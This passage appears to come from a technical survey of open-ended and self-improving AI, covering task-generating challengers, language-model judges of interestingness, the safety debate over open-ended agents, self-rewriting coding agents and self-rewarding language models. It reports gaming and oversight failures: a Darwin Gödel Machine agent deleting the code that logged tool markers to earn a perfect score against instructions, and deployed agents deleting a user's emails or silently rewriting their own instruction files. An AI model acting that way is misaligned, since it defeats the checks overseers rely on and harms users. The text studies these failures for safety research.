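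*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) moves the check to a later stage, after the challenger has been rewarded for writing the tasks. The system is meant to handle tasks without a single correct answer, so a judge model, which also trains during the run, scores each answer from 0 to 1. The challenger receives 1 minus the average score, minus a penalty for repetition. A task on which every answer scores 0 therefore receives the highest reward, even if it is impossible. When the program later chooses tasks for the solver, it keeps those with the widest spread of scores, which removes tasks on which all the answers are equally bad.

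| System | What decides whether an answer is good | Filter for difficulty | Filter for variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| POET | Simulated physics and a fixed reward | Scores from 50 to 300 | Distance from current and past courses |
| Absolute Zero | Running the code | Hard questions earn more, unsolved ones nothing | None in the challenger's reward |
| R-Zero | Majority vote | Highest reward at $p = 0.5$ | Penalty for repetition |
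| SPICE | The source document | Highest reward when half the answers are right | Questions based on a large collection of documents |
| J-Zero | A judge model that also trains | Low scores for the challenger, then a wide spread for the solver | Penalty for repetition |

All these systems keep some version of POET's difficulty limits, but their checks on variety are weaker. J-Zero groups tasks with overlapping wording and penalises each task in proportion to its group's share of the current batch. It does not compare tasks with those in earlier batches, so the challenger can return to old tasks without a penalty, as novelty search can without an archive. Because it compares only wording, it can also treat two questions that call for the same reasoning as different, which is the weakness that PATA-EC was meant to correct in POET.

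The table also leaves out transfers, which have no real counterpart in challenger-solver systems. POET runs many pairs of courses and walkers, and a skill learned in one pair can help another that is stuck. A challenger and solver usually form a single pair, so if they settle on a narrow kind of question, there is no parallel line of problems to draw them out of it. Yu and colleagues report that self-generated questions tend to converge on familiar material, and that systems like R-Zero often stop improving early or get worse.

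The systems differ most importantly in how they decide that an answer is right. Python runs a program the same way no matter how often the solver has made the same mistake, and a SPICE document contains the answer before the solver sees the question. In R-Zero, the majority answer counts as correct, so $p$ is the share of attempts that agree with the majority. The difficulty filter therefore depends on the same votes as the solver's reward. If the challenger writes an ambiguous question and the solver's answers split evenly between two readings, $p$ is 0.5 and the question earns the highest possible reward, even though it has no single correct answer.

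## Interestingness and the dispute over safe open-ended systems

POET can count the new courses it has created and solved, but the count doesn't show how many were worth solving. Researchers call the quality that makes a course worth solving *interestingness*. It matters most in *open-ended* systems, which are meant to keep producing new things indefinitely.

### A definition that depends on the observer

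Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness by how well an observer can predict a system's outputs. The observer sees the outputs in order and keeps a statistical model of them. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's average error in predicting output $T$ after seeing the first $t$ outputs. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

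- **Novelty.** For any $t$ and any later output $T$, there is a still later output $T'$ with $\ell(t,T') > \ell(t,T)$.
- **Learnability.** For any output $T$, seeing more of what came before reduces the error, so $\ell(t',T) < \ell(t,T)$ whenever $t < t' < T$.

These invented errors fit both conditions:

| Outputs seen so far | Error on output 2 | Error on output 3 | Error on output 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
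| 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | – | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | – | – | 4 |

The errors rise along each row, which is novelty, and fall down each column, which is learnability.

Hughes and colleagues use two televisions to show why the definition needs both novelty and learnability. The first shows random static. An observer soon learns how often each shade appears, and after that no later picture is harder to predict than an earlier one, so the static isn't novel. On the second, someone keeps switching to a new channel at random. Each switch surprises the observer, but the old channels don't help predict the next one, so the sequence isn't learnable.

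Neither condition requires an output to be valuable to people. Hughes and colleagues leave that to the observer's choice of error measure, so the interesting parts of an output are the features the observer decides to learn about. For example, a research student reading another laboratory's papers studies the method and ignores the font. But people can find something both surprising and instructive without wanting more of it. A toxicologist might learn a great deal from a system that kept inventing stronger poisons. Hughes and colleagues also warn that in a field as broad as mathematics, an open-ended system may end up producing obscure theorems.

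The answer also depends on the observer. Go experts found the moves of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, surprising and instructive. An oracle that knew perfect play would find nothing new in them, and an average player would eventually be unable to learn from them.

The definition allows a system to observe itself. If the results feed back into the system's own improvement, Hughes and colleagues call it a "proxy observer", and the system then computes its own criterion. They give human observers priority because a system with a better memory than ours might go on judging itself open-ended after people could no longer follow it.

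### OMNI

In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) use a language model to judge what is interesting. They reason that people constantly write about what they find interesting or boring, so a model trained on that writing should have learned their taste.

OMNI chooses practice tasks for a reinforcement learning agent. It starts from *learning progress*, an older method that compares the agent's recent success rate on each task with a slower-moving average and favours tasks where the two differ. This avoids tasks that are too hard or already mastered, but not trivial variations, so an agent that has learned to collect two pieces of wood can go on to collecting three, then four.

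OMNI uses a language model to filter tasks by interestingness. The prompt contains a description of the environment, a request for "interestingly different" skills, and lists of the tasks the agent already does well and the candidates to learn next. If the model labels a candidate boring, OMNI multiplies that task's chance of selection by 0.001 before rescaling.

Zhang and colleagues tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, and in BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions. A third test used AI2-THOR, a simulated kitchen with no limit on the number of tasks, where GPT-4 also invented the tasks. The table shows the median number of tasks learned over ten runs. A task counted as learned at a success rate of 20 per cent in Crafter and BabyAI and 60 per cent in AI2-THOR.

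| Environment | Random choice | Learning progress | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, all tasks | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter, the 15 "interesting" tasks | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI, 1,364 tasks | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR, unlimited tasks | 0 | 2 | 13 |

The clearest result comes from Crafter, where Zhang and colleagues mixed the 15 interesting tasks with 90 boring ones, such as "collect 7 wood", and 1,023 that the agent always failed. OMNI did almost as well as an "oracle" version that was told which tasks they had labelled interesting. It also beat learning progress when the boring tasks were compounds of interesting ones, or the same task in different words. However, the researchers had decided in advance that repeats were boring, so these experiments show that a language model can recognise redundancy. They provide much less evidence about whether it can tell which of two unfamiliar skills is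 more worth having.

The kitchen result is harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues tested each method only on tasks that had come up in training, and the other two methods drew random tasks that were mostly too difficult. OMNI's lead of 13 to 2 may therefore be due more to GPT-4 choosing tasks the agent could manage than to it choosing interesting ones.

### Is a language model's taste an anchor?

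The judge's weights are an anchor, since they come from human writing and the agent can't alter them. The verdicts can still change because the prompt includes the agent's record. In the notation $C_t = F(H_t, A)$, the frozen model belongs to $A$ and the list of mastered tasks to $H_t$. The judge may rate "collect wood" as interesting at the start and boring once the agent can do it, even though the model hasn't changed. Novelty search has the same structure.

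That change is intended, so it isn't drift. But an error in the record could mislead the judge. In Crafter and BabyAI, the environment's own rules determine whether the agent has completed a task. In the kitchen, GPT-4 also writes the test for success. For its proposed task "Slice the potato with the knife", it wrote a test that checks that the potato is visible, then that the knife is visible, then that the potato is sliced. The test doesn't check whether the agent used the knife. If an agent passed such a test without learning the skill, the skill would be added to the list of things it does well, and the next proposals would build on it.

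Over-optimisation is another risk. Zhang and colleagues expect any model of interestingness to show faults once something optimises against it, for example when a task generator is trained to produce tasks that the judge labels interesting. Their experiments didn't do this, since the agent was rewarded for completing tasks, not for making them sound interesting. The judge's near-perfect agreement with the oracle was therefore measured without optimisation against it, and may not last in a system that trains on its verdicts. Zhang and colleagues suggest updating the judge with fresh human evaluations as often as necessary.

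### The argument that nobody can certify alignment in advance

In the position paper *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) adopt the definition of Hughes and colleagues and draw a warning from it. Their argument can be set out in four steps:

1. An open-ended system has no fixed objective. With a fixed reward, people can at least expect high-reward behaviour to be more likely than low-reward behaviour.
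2. Its outputs are unpredictable. By the novelty condition, whatever an observer knows today, some later output will be harder to predict.
3. Its values emerge from the way it runs and can change, so guidance that worked earlier may stop working.
4. A finding that its outputs are aligned with human values today therefore doesn't cover its later outputs.

They express the last step as a formula. Let $M_t$ be the observer's model at time $t$, and let $L_{\text{align}}(M_t, x)$ be the *alignment loss* that this model assigns to an output $x$, with lower values for outputs that fit human values better. The observer certifies a future output $x_{t'}$ if its expected loss is at most some threshold $\epsilon$. Certification fails if there are times $t < t' < t^*$ with

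$$\mathbb{E}[L_{\text{align}}(M_t, x_{t'})] \le \epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}[L_{\text{align}}(M_t, x_{t^*})] > \epsilon.$$

In other words, one output passes and a later one doesn't.

Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that this condition doesn't follow from novelty and learnability alone, because it needs a separate account of human values. The condition also isn't specific to open-ended systems, since a chatbot with frozen weights meets it by giving a good answer today and a harmful one tomorrow. The formula also scores both outputs by the observer's standard at time $t$, so a later output that does harm this standard doesn't capture receives a low loss and passes. The formula therefore can't detect a fault in the standard itself, which is the most important failure for a self-computed criterion.

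Their real-world examples involve OpenClaw, a software agent that people run on their own accounts. In one reported case, an agent's memory filled up, the program that condensed it dropped an instruction to ask before acting, and the agent began deleting its user's emails. The failure was serious, but it was caused by the lost instruction, not by a search for novelty. In another report, which fits the argument better, an agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to the file that guides its behaviour, and nobody noticed for two weeks.

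### Testing the premises against POET

Hughes and colleagues consider POET to be open-ended for at least some time, although its walking reward and its score limits for courses are fixed. OMNI also has fixed parts, namely a frozen judge and its instructions. Neither system has a description of the product its designers want.

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) describes this gap more precisely by separating the *ideal objective*, which is what the designer hopes for, from the *explicit incentives*, which are what the program rewards, and the *agent incentives*, which are the goals the resulting agents pursue. Biological evolution has always rewarded survival and reproduction, but nobody could have predicted human desires from that rule. So a weaker version of the first premise still holds, that knowing a fixed incentive may reveal very little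 about what a long search will produce.

Ecoffet and colleagues add that a gap between levels can be desirable. People use contraception and pursue justice, art and friendship, none of which maximises their number of descendants. By the definition of drift used here, an agent that abandons its coded incentive hasn't drifted if it moves towards what people would choose on reflection. But the human case is a single example, and it gives no reason to expect another such gap to turn out as well.

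The second premise conflates not knowing which output a system will produce with not knowing what kind of output it will produce. Nobody can predict the terrain of POET's thousandth course, but it will still be a course for a simulated walker. If every output a system can produce has an alignment loss below $\epsilon$, certification cannot fail in the sense of the formula, however surprising the outputs are. Novelty also doesn't require prediction errors to grow without bound, since errors of 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on keep rising without ever reaching 2.

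This kind of assurance can limit novelty. Hughes and colleagues expect POET to stop producing anything new once its walkers can cross every terrain that the course format can describe, so the format that keeps POET harmless will also end its inventions. Not every harmless domain has this limit, since there is no obvious end to the supply of harmless melodies. But the systems that worry Sheth and colleagues write code, use tools and act on real accounts. The range of things they can do is far too wide to declare harmless in advance, and the second premise is much more convincing for them.

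The third premise suggests checking repeatedly instead of once. Learnability seems to help, because an observer who keeps watching gets better at predicting any given output, but it may not be enough. In the table of invented errors, every column improves as the observer sees more, yet the last forecast before each output has an error of 2, then 3, then 4, so the observer is more surprised each time. Repeated certification works only if short-range forecasts stay accurate. Neither condition in the definition guarantees this, so it has to be measured in each system.

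### The case for building and steering such systems

Hughes and colleagues accept most of these dangers but argue that an artificial superhuman intelligence would have to be open-ended, because it must create knowledge that no fixed collection of data contains. They also expect people to need open-ended discovery to manage the risks such an intelligence brings.

Their definition also implies that a system stops being open-ended for people when they can no longer understand what it produces, because it is no longer learnable for them. Keeping people informed is therefore part of making the system useful as well as safe. This gives developers a good reason to want understandable systems, but it doesn't ensure that a system stays understandable, since it could keep running after people had stopped understanding it.

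They point out that language models like OMNI's judge can steer a search towards things people care about, and that people can also steer it by choosing among outputs as it runs. They concede that nobody yet knows how to direct an open-ended system towards an objective effectively while keeping it open-ended.

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Hughes and colleagues want safety and open-endedness researched together, and say that nobody should build a system with the problems they list. Sheth and colleagues don't want to restrict creative search in general, and would allow it more freedom in art and games than in robotics or medicine. They respond to the objection that caution could slow valuable science by saying that finding risks early also prevents harsher regulation later. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much must be known before deployment,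 which general arguments about unpredictability can't settle.

Ecoffet and colleagues suggest measuring the predictability of an open-ended search by running it for a while, copying it, and continuing the copies with different random seeds. Copies of POET might produce terrain with completely different bumps and still train the same range of skills. The features that matter for safety would then be predictable even though the details were not.

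They would measure steerability by training a controller that is given an exact goal and learns which incentives make the search reach it. This tests only whether the search responds to direction and leaves aside the difficulty of specifying what people want.

They also propose tests of *selective discovery*, finding good outputs without ever trying catastrophic ones. In MAP-Elites, a program would have to find strong solutions for a list of desired cells without ever finding one for a forbidden cell. In a simpler version, novelty search would have to find as many new behaviours as possible without ever testing a robot that crashes into a wall. The restriction matters because filtering outputs after testing is too late if the test itself does the damage.

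People's attempts to control nature have had mixed results. Breeders turned wolves into dogs, and foxes became tame within 30 generations of selection. But when people brought cane toads to Australia to control a pest, the toads failed to control it and devastated the country's wildlife. Ecoffet and colleagues offer few confident recommendations.

### Agents that rewrite themselves

Agents that edit their own code come closest to what the warning describes. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a system that starts with a single coding agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. At each step, the program picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few children. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes an improvement and changes its own code. The new version enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code.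 The underlying language model stays frozen.

After 80 steps, the best agent solved 50.0 per cent of tasks on SWE-bench, which tests repairs to real Python software, compared with 20.0 per cent for the original agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score on the full benchmark rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent.

People assembled the benchmark tasks used to select among the system's variants, and no agent can change those tasks or the rule for choosing parents. The system's history has a smaller influence. It makes agents that already have many children less likely to be chosen as parents, and on SWE-bench it helps decide which agents get a longer test. Zhang and colleagues leave evolving the tasks along with the agents to future work.

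A fixed benchmark can still reward skills that are useful only on that benchmark, so the researchers also tested the best agent from each benchmark on the other. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, about double the original agent's score. The agent evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5 per cent on SWE-bench, a much smaller gain over the original agent's 20.0 per cent. Some of what the agents learned was therefore general, but how much depended on which benchmark they had evolved on.

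In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also let the agent rewrite the procedure that proposes improvements. On one task, predicting whether a conference accepted a paper, the score rose from 0 to 0.710. Part of that gain came from learning to answer in the required format, which the first agent never did.

*Hyperagents* reports that its tasks and evaluation are fixed, as is the rule for choosing parents in its main experiments, though a preliminary experiment let the system change that rule. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) calls it and a related system "fully open-ended", which overstates how open-ended *Hyperagents* is. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), another descendant, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, guides its search by a score for a whole *clade*, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. Such a score gives the run's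 history more influence over which agents reproduce.

Fixed scoring didn't prevent cheating in the Darwin Gödel Machine. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop agents from inventing tool results, such as reporting that tests they had never run had passed. The agent's code recorded special markers whenever it used a tool. If those markers appeared in the language model's ordinary text, the scoring program treated this as a sign of a made-up result. After two rounds of changes, one agent earned the perfect score of 2.0 by removing the code that recorded the markers, against instructions, which left the scoring program with nothing to detect. It ranked above another agent that had reached 1.67 without cheating.

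The agents could not change the scoring program, and the researchers hid it from them because agents cheated more often when they could see it. But the program relied on records that the agents' own code produced, and the agents could rewrite that code.

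## Language models that grade their own answers

Unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine, which kept its scoring program out of the agents' reach, a self-rewarding language model uses the same weights to write answers and grade them. A training step that changes the answers can therefore also change the grading standard. Yuan and colleagues introduced the method in 2024, and later systems either fix problems in it or train the judge in another way.

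### The recipe

Yuan and colleagues started with Llama 2 70B, a language model from Meta, and two sets of examples from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations. The first set held 3,200 questions with answers that people had written and ranked highly. The second was for teaching the model to grade answers. People had ranked several answers to each question but had not scored them, so an early version of the model wrote scores and justifications. The researchers kept a grading only if its scores put the answers in the same order as the human ranking, and ended up with 1,630 gradings.

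Each round of self-training then has five steps:

1. A separate, fixed model writes new questions in the style of the human ones.
2. The current model answers each question four times.
3. The same model grades every answer out of five.
4. The program pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, and drops the question if their scores are equal.
5. DPO trains the model on these pairs, and the new model takes over both jobs.

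If the four answers score 3.7, 4.3, 4.0 and 2.7, the second and fourth are paired as winner and loser, and the other two go unused. The first round produced 3,964 pairs and the next produced 6,942.

The contrast within each pair seems to matter. Yuan and colleagues also tried training the model to imitate only its own top-scoring answers. They added 11,254 answers with a perfect 5, and the resulting model did no better than one trained on the human examples alone.

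### What improved and what grew

Model 1 in the table was trained only on the human-derived examples, and each later model had one more round of self-training. The win rate is how often GPT-4 judged a model's answer better than GPT-4 Turbo's.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate (per cent) | 9.94 | 15.38 | 20.44 | 22.97 |
| Judge's agreement with human rankings (per cent of pairs) | 78.7 | 80.4 | 81.7 | Not reported |
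| Average answer length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 | Not reported |

The answers and the judge both improved, whereas a frozen reward model cannot improve. The win rate rose by 5.44, 5.06 and then 2.53 points, and Yuan and colleagues expect the gains to die out.

Answers also became 2.3 times as long. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that longer answers tend to get higher ratings, which may explain part of the gain. Their grading instructions may have encouraged length, since answers earn points for covering the question and being comprehensive, and only the fifth point mentions leaving out extraneous material. In a blind comparison on 50 questions, human raters also preferred the later models by growing margins. This makes the gain less likely to be just a quirk of GPT-4, but the raters were the paper's authors, and people can favour long answers too.

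Self-training raised the judge's agreement with people less than the human data did. Before it saw any grading examples, the model agreed with people on 65.1 per cent of pairs. The 1,630 examples raised that to 78.7 per cent, and two rounds of self-training added another 3 points. The wording of the instructions had a larger effect than either. When the instructions presented the five grades as a multiple-choice question, the model agreed with people on only 26.6 per cent of pairs, compared with 65.1 per cent for the additive version.

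The agreement test also used answers written by people, so it measured whether the judge could still rank those, but not whether it could rank the long answers that the model had started to write and that it graded in training. The judge's accuracy at the top of the scale matters most, because the winners come from there, and it didn't rise steadily. Among answers that the judge gave a perfect score, the share that people had also ranked first rose from 41.5 per cent to 44.3, then fell to 43.2.

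Between Models 1 and 3, scores fell from 57.5 to 53.1 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and from 35.5 to 31.9 on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. Self-training brought little improvement in mathematics and logical reasoning. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the Open Assistant questions have little to do with these tests. If so, few of the answers the judge graded could have revealed the decline, because they were answers to questions like those in Open Assistant.

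### What the loop did not compute

People supplied the seed answers, the grading instructions and the rankings behind the grading examples. A fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote the new questions. Every 200 training steps, Claude 2, another outside model, compared the model's latest and previous answers to 253 questions. The researchers used these verdicts, rather than the model's own scores, to decide when to stop each round.

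Yuan and colleagues also trained a version of the model without the grading examples. It often failed to give its scores in the right format, and the scores it did give mostly converged on 4. The rule for making training pairs discards ties, so the two rounds of self-training yielded only 541 and 429 pairs. The model still improved, but it fell further behind the full version in each round. A judge that gives every answer a 4 is no longer useful, but discarding ties keeps it from causing a runaway.

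The fixed question-writer looks easier to replace. In 30 trials, Models 1, 2 and 3 could all write new questions when shown examples, although Models 2 and 3 also tended to answer them.

### Repairs to the recipe

The original self-training recipe trains the model to answer, and its judging improves only as a by-product. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* that this is why such methods level off quickly. In their version, the model also assesses its own gradings, a role they call the meta-judge. According to *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), this further improves the agreement of the model's judgments. The meta-judge's assessments are used to train the judge, but the two have the same weights, so both can miss the same error.

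Another weakness is that many of the model's preference labels are wrong. CREAM, a method that Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, compares how successive versions of the model rank the same answers. It uses the level of agreement to weight two opposite lessons. In simplified form, with agreement $w$ between 0 and 1, training reduces

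$$w\,L(y_w \succ y_l) + (1-w)\,L(y_l \succ y_w),$$

where $L$ is the DPO loss for the ordering in brackets. If the versions agree completely, this is ordinary DPO. At $w = 0.5$ the lessons balance, and training pulls the model back towards having no more preference between the two answers than its reference copy had.

*Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes a related method, SCIR, which looks for agreement among different reward signals inside a single model. One of its judging prompts instructs the judge to choose between two answers while ignoring their length, their order and the names of the assistants. Both methods can reduce errors that vary from one version or prompt to another. They can't detect a bias that stays the same, such as a constant preference for longer answers, because the biased judgments agree with each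 other.

The third problem comes from the pairs themselves. As a model improves, its best and worst answers to a question can become very similar. The DPO update follows the direction

$$\nabla \log \pi(y_w) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l),$$

and when the winner and loser are almost the same, the two terms nearly cancel. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) separates them in time, with losing answers from a past model and winning ones from a future model. This preserves the contrast, but if the later model has drifted, its answers make bad winners.

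### How a shared judge spreads mistakes

Zhu and colleagues measured how accurate a model's grading must be for self-training to work. Unlike Yuan and colleagues, they tested each judge on the model's own current answers, using GPT-5's verdicts as the reference. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on safety questions, where its verdicts initially matched GPT-5's 84.8 per cent of the time. They then flipped some of the matching verdicts and retrained the model from the same starting point.

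| Labels matching GPT-5 at the start (per cent) | Answer quality after three rounds (from 89.9) |
|---|---|
| 84.8, no labels changed | 92.2 |
| 80.6 | 90.2 |
| 72.1 | 76.6 |
| 17.0 | 11.6 |

A modest loss of accuracy turned improvement into decline. When the researchers corrected wrong labels instead, quality rose as high as 95.6. The turning point depends on the model and the task.

Zhu and colleagues repeated the damaged runs with a frozen judge to find out how much of the harm came from changes in the judge. Both versions had the same first update. After that, in the run that started at 72.1 per cent, quality fell by another 12.8 points with the self-updating judge and by 0.1 with the frozen one. In the run that started at 17.0 per cent, it fell by another 48.8 points with the self-updating judge and by 6.0 with the frozen one. Most of the later damage therefore came from the feedback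 between answers and judge. The experiment directly shows the effect of this link, which the number $B$ represented in the illustration of a self-grading model that favours long answers.

The mathematics of a single update explains why the link can help or harm. Let $L_J$ measure the judge's error, let $g$ be the gradient that trains the answers, and let $\eta$ be the size of the step. For a small step,

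$$\Delta L_J \approx -\eta\,\langle \nabla L_J,\, g\rangle.$$

If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, their inner product is positive, and practice at answering also makes the judge more accurate. This may be what happened in Yuan and colleagues' experiment. If bad labels turn $g$ far enough away from the other gradient, the product becomes negative and the judge gets worse, so it can then produce more bad labels. Zhu and colleagues prove both results for only one step and leave open how the steps add up over many rounds.

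Collapse can happen without deliberate damage. When Zhu and colleagues ran the ordinary recipe on a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, answer quality fell from 88.6 to 45.4 and agreement with GPT-5 from 71.8 to 44.4. They then limited how much training could change the judge. At the start of each round, they identified the weight changes that would most directly alter the model's verdicts on 16 sample answers, and removed half of that component from every update. With this restriction, quality fell only to 84.4. In three stronger models, the restriction lowered scores by only 0.2 to 0.3 points.

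### The argument that fixed judges go stale

If a changing judge can do this much harm, freezing it looks like the obvious answer. The case against freezing is that a judge becomes less useful as the answers it grades improve. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) makes the argument precise. Let $E(y)$ be the judge's score for an answer. If training moves a little probability from answer $y_j$ to answer $y_i$, the expected score changes at the rate

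$$E(y_i) - E(y_j).$$

A judge that gives two answers 0.9 provides no reason to prefer either, even if people would easily choose between them. Broad requirements such as clarity separate weak answers well, but nearly all strong answers satisfy them. The remaining differences are more specific, such as a missed instruction or a flawed step in the reasoning.

In DynamicRubric, one model reads a set of answers from the current generator and then writes yes-or-no questions for grading them, each with a weight from 1 to 5. A frozen verifier applies the questions to every answer, and an answer's score is the weighted share of questions it passes. Training rewards the question-writer for questions that some answers pass and others fail. If a share $v$ of the answers pass a question, the question earns $v(1-v)$. With four answers, a question that all of them pass earns 0, and one that two pass earns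 0.25.

This reward doesn't measure which answers are better. Turning every yes into a no would reverse the ranking but leave the reward unchanged. To anchor the ranking, the system also rewards questions that correctly order the answers in an existing dataset, which has seven ranked answers to each prompt.

The anchor made only a small difference. Average accuracy on six tests of judgment was 58.1 per cent with both rewards, 56.9 without the ranked answers and 52.7 without the reward for dividing the set. The same model scored 37.8 before training. Some of that rise may come from breaking ties. On one test with only two options, the untrained model scored well below 50 per cent, which random guessing would not do unless ties counted as failures. The frozen verifier and the question-writer's earlier training also supply information about what makes a good answer. The result therefore shows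 that dividing answers helped in a system that already had this information, but not that it would be enough in a system without it.

To test the claim about staleness, the researchers trained a question-writer on the original generator's answers and used it to train the generator. Training the question-writer further on the new generator's answers made it a better judge, while training it further on the old answers could make it worse. When they trained the generator again, the updated question-writer improved the generator's results on all four writing benchmarks, and the old one produced smaller gains. This is fairly direct evidence that a judge becomes less useful as outputs change, though the old judge still helped and the comparison covers only one extra round.

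A version of the system now serves WeChat Search, which handles tens of millions of requests a day. In a live comparison with the previous model, it increased searches, time spent and positive user actions. These measure use, which can rise even if the answers don't improve. Its operators refresh the ranked answers to correct the direction of the judge's feedback as their objectives change.

### J-Zero's judge and the pairs that train it

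The challenger and solver in J-Zero have a separate judge with its own weights, so training the solver doesn't directly alter the judge. Chu and colleagues also avoid training the judge on its own verdicts, since that could reinforce its biases. They use pairs of answers whose order is supposed to follow from how the system produced them:

- **Different roles.** The solver's answer should beat the challenger's answer to the same task, because only the solver has practised answering.
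- **Different methods.** An answer built from solutions to smaller subtasks should beat one that the solver writes in a single attempt.

The first kind of pair shows the judge work below the solver's usual level, and the second is meant to show it work above that level. After ten rounds, the judge's average accuracy on RM-Bench, an outside test with known better answers, rose from 92.61 to 93.95 per cent. Accuracy rose from 85.08 to 89.85 per cent on hard cases, where the better answer has the plainer style, and fell slightly on easy cases, where the better answer is more elaborate. Style alone therefore had less influence on the judge's choices, which is encouraging because answers grew longer in Yuan and colleagues' loop.

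The labels were much less reliable than the argument for them suggests. Chu and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to compare the answers in each pair. It chose the solver's answer over the challenger's 87.9 per cent of the time at first, falling to about 66 per cent as the tasks became harder. It chose the answer built from subtasks only 21.1 per cent of the time in the first round and less than half the time until the fourth, though this later reached 70 to 80 per cent. Since the two kinds of pair were equally common, only about 55 per cent of the first round's labels were right by this measure.

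A version with a frozen judge kept pace with the full system for the first three rounds and then levelled off. It finished at 52.72 on tasks with checkable answers and 16.37 on open-ended ones, compared with 54.38 and 20.81 for the full system. The timing fits the argument about staleness, as does the larger gain on open-ended tasks, where there is no correct answer to compare the judge's opinion with. Updating a smaller judge still helped, but the overall gain fell from 3.05 points to 1.66.

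J-Zero's judge starts as a ready-made reward model that already scored above 92 per cent on RM-Bench, although the name refers to "zero data". Chu and colleagues also stopped each method when its benchmark average began to fall and reported the last version before the decline. The experiment shows that an already competent judge can adapt usefully for ten rounds, but not that a loop can create a good judge from nothing or detect when to stop.

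### When a judge must stop training itself

*RecurSE* (Liu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) addresses stopping directly. It trains a model to judge answers against lists of rules. For each rule, the model writes its reasoning and a yes-or-no verdict, and a copy of the model, called the checker, grades that reasoning. The checker's grade is the only reward. The program updates the checker after every training step, so the model and its checker change together.

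In an early design, the checker also answered yes or no. The researchers describe its score as

$$S = aU + bB + \varepsilon,$$

where $U$ is the real quality of the reasoning, $B$ is a bias towards the word "yes", and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Because the two roles shared weights and a format, training that made the judge say yes more often had the same effect on the checker. Between steps 10 and 100, the reward rose from 0.465 to 0.698 while accuracy moved only from 0.729 to 0.730. Here was a runaway in miniature.

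Liu and colleagues then had the checker give a single grade from 0 to 4, which removed an easy way for the loop to raise its own reward. The reward rose from 0.484 to 0.656, and this time accuracy also rose, from 0.724 to 0.787.

It had not made the loop safe to run indefinitely. The next table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, from before training to the end of training. The last row is a correlation with human ratings, and the other rows are percentages.

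| Test | Before training | Step 130 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard rules, with answers verified by people | 60.8 | 73.7 | 75.9 |
| Full lists of rules for similar tasks | 92.1 | 95.3 | 89.7 |
| HealthBench (medical answers) | 82.5 | 85.9 | 82.9 |
| RubricBench (choices between two answers) | 76.0 | 79.1 | 77.8 |
| ProfBench (professional tasks) | 73.1 | 74.7 | 71.5 |
| CheckEval (summaries) | 0.422 | 0.441 | 0.345 |

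After step 130, the judge kept improving on the hard rules but got worse at everything else. On three of the tests, it ended below its starting point. Someone tracking only the first row would have missed this decline and continued training.

Liu and colleagues chose step 130 with a measure that also covers the checker. It combines the judge's accuracy $A$ on the hard rules with the checker's average error $e$, scaled from 0 to 1:

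$$V = \frac{A + 2(1-e)}{3}.$$

The checker's error counts twice because training compares two of its grades at a time, and the error in their difference can be as large as the two errors combined. $V$ peaked near step 130, after which the checker's grades became less accurate. Computing $V$ requires a set of 100 prompts with human-verified answers. This set is never used in the reward, but it determines which version of the judge is kept, so people still control the outcome at that point.

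A set that small gives an imprecise answer. The peak value of $V$ was 0.742, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.685 to 0.797, although repeated tests on parts of the set always picked step 130 or 140. Stopping early also mattered less in other models. A 27-billion-parameter version lost little by the end of training, and its final RubricBench score was higher than its score at the chosen stopping point.

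The table compares moving and fixed checkers using results from the same study. Each cell gives the score at the best checkpoint, then the score at the end of training.

| Test | Checker that updates with the judge | Frozen copy of the original model | Fixed 27-billion-parameter model | Majority vote among the judge's own verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard rules | 73.7 / 75.9 | 62.7 / 61.3 | 73.1 / 72.4 | 65.3 / 56.5 |
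| HealthBench | 85.9 / 82.9 | 85.0 / 76.0 | 79.8 / 79.7 | 82.5 / 83.5 |
| RubricBench | 79.1 / 77.8 | 76.5 / 77.8 | 79.9 / 79.4 | 73.1 / 73.0 |
| CheckEval | 0.441 / 0.345 | 0.442 / 0.454 | 0.471 / 0.459 | 0.447 / 0.435 |

The results in Liu and colleagues' table support a weaker claim than their statement that it is "indispensable" for judge and checker to evolve together. The updating checker clearly beat a frozen copy of the same model on the hard rules. But the larger fixed model nearly matched the updating checker on those rules and beat it on RubricBench and CheckEval, and the larger model's results barely changed between the best checkpoint and the end of training. On HealthBench, however, the judge trained with the larger model did worse than the untrained judge.

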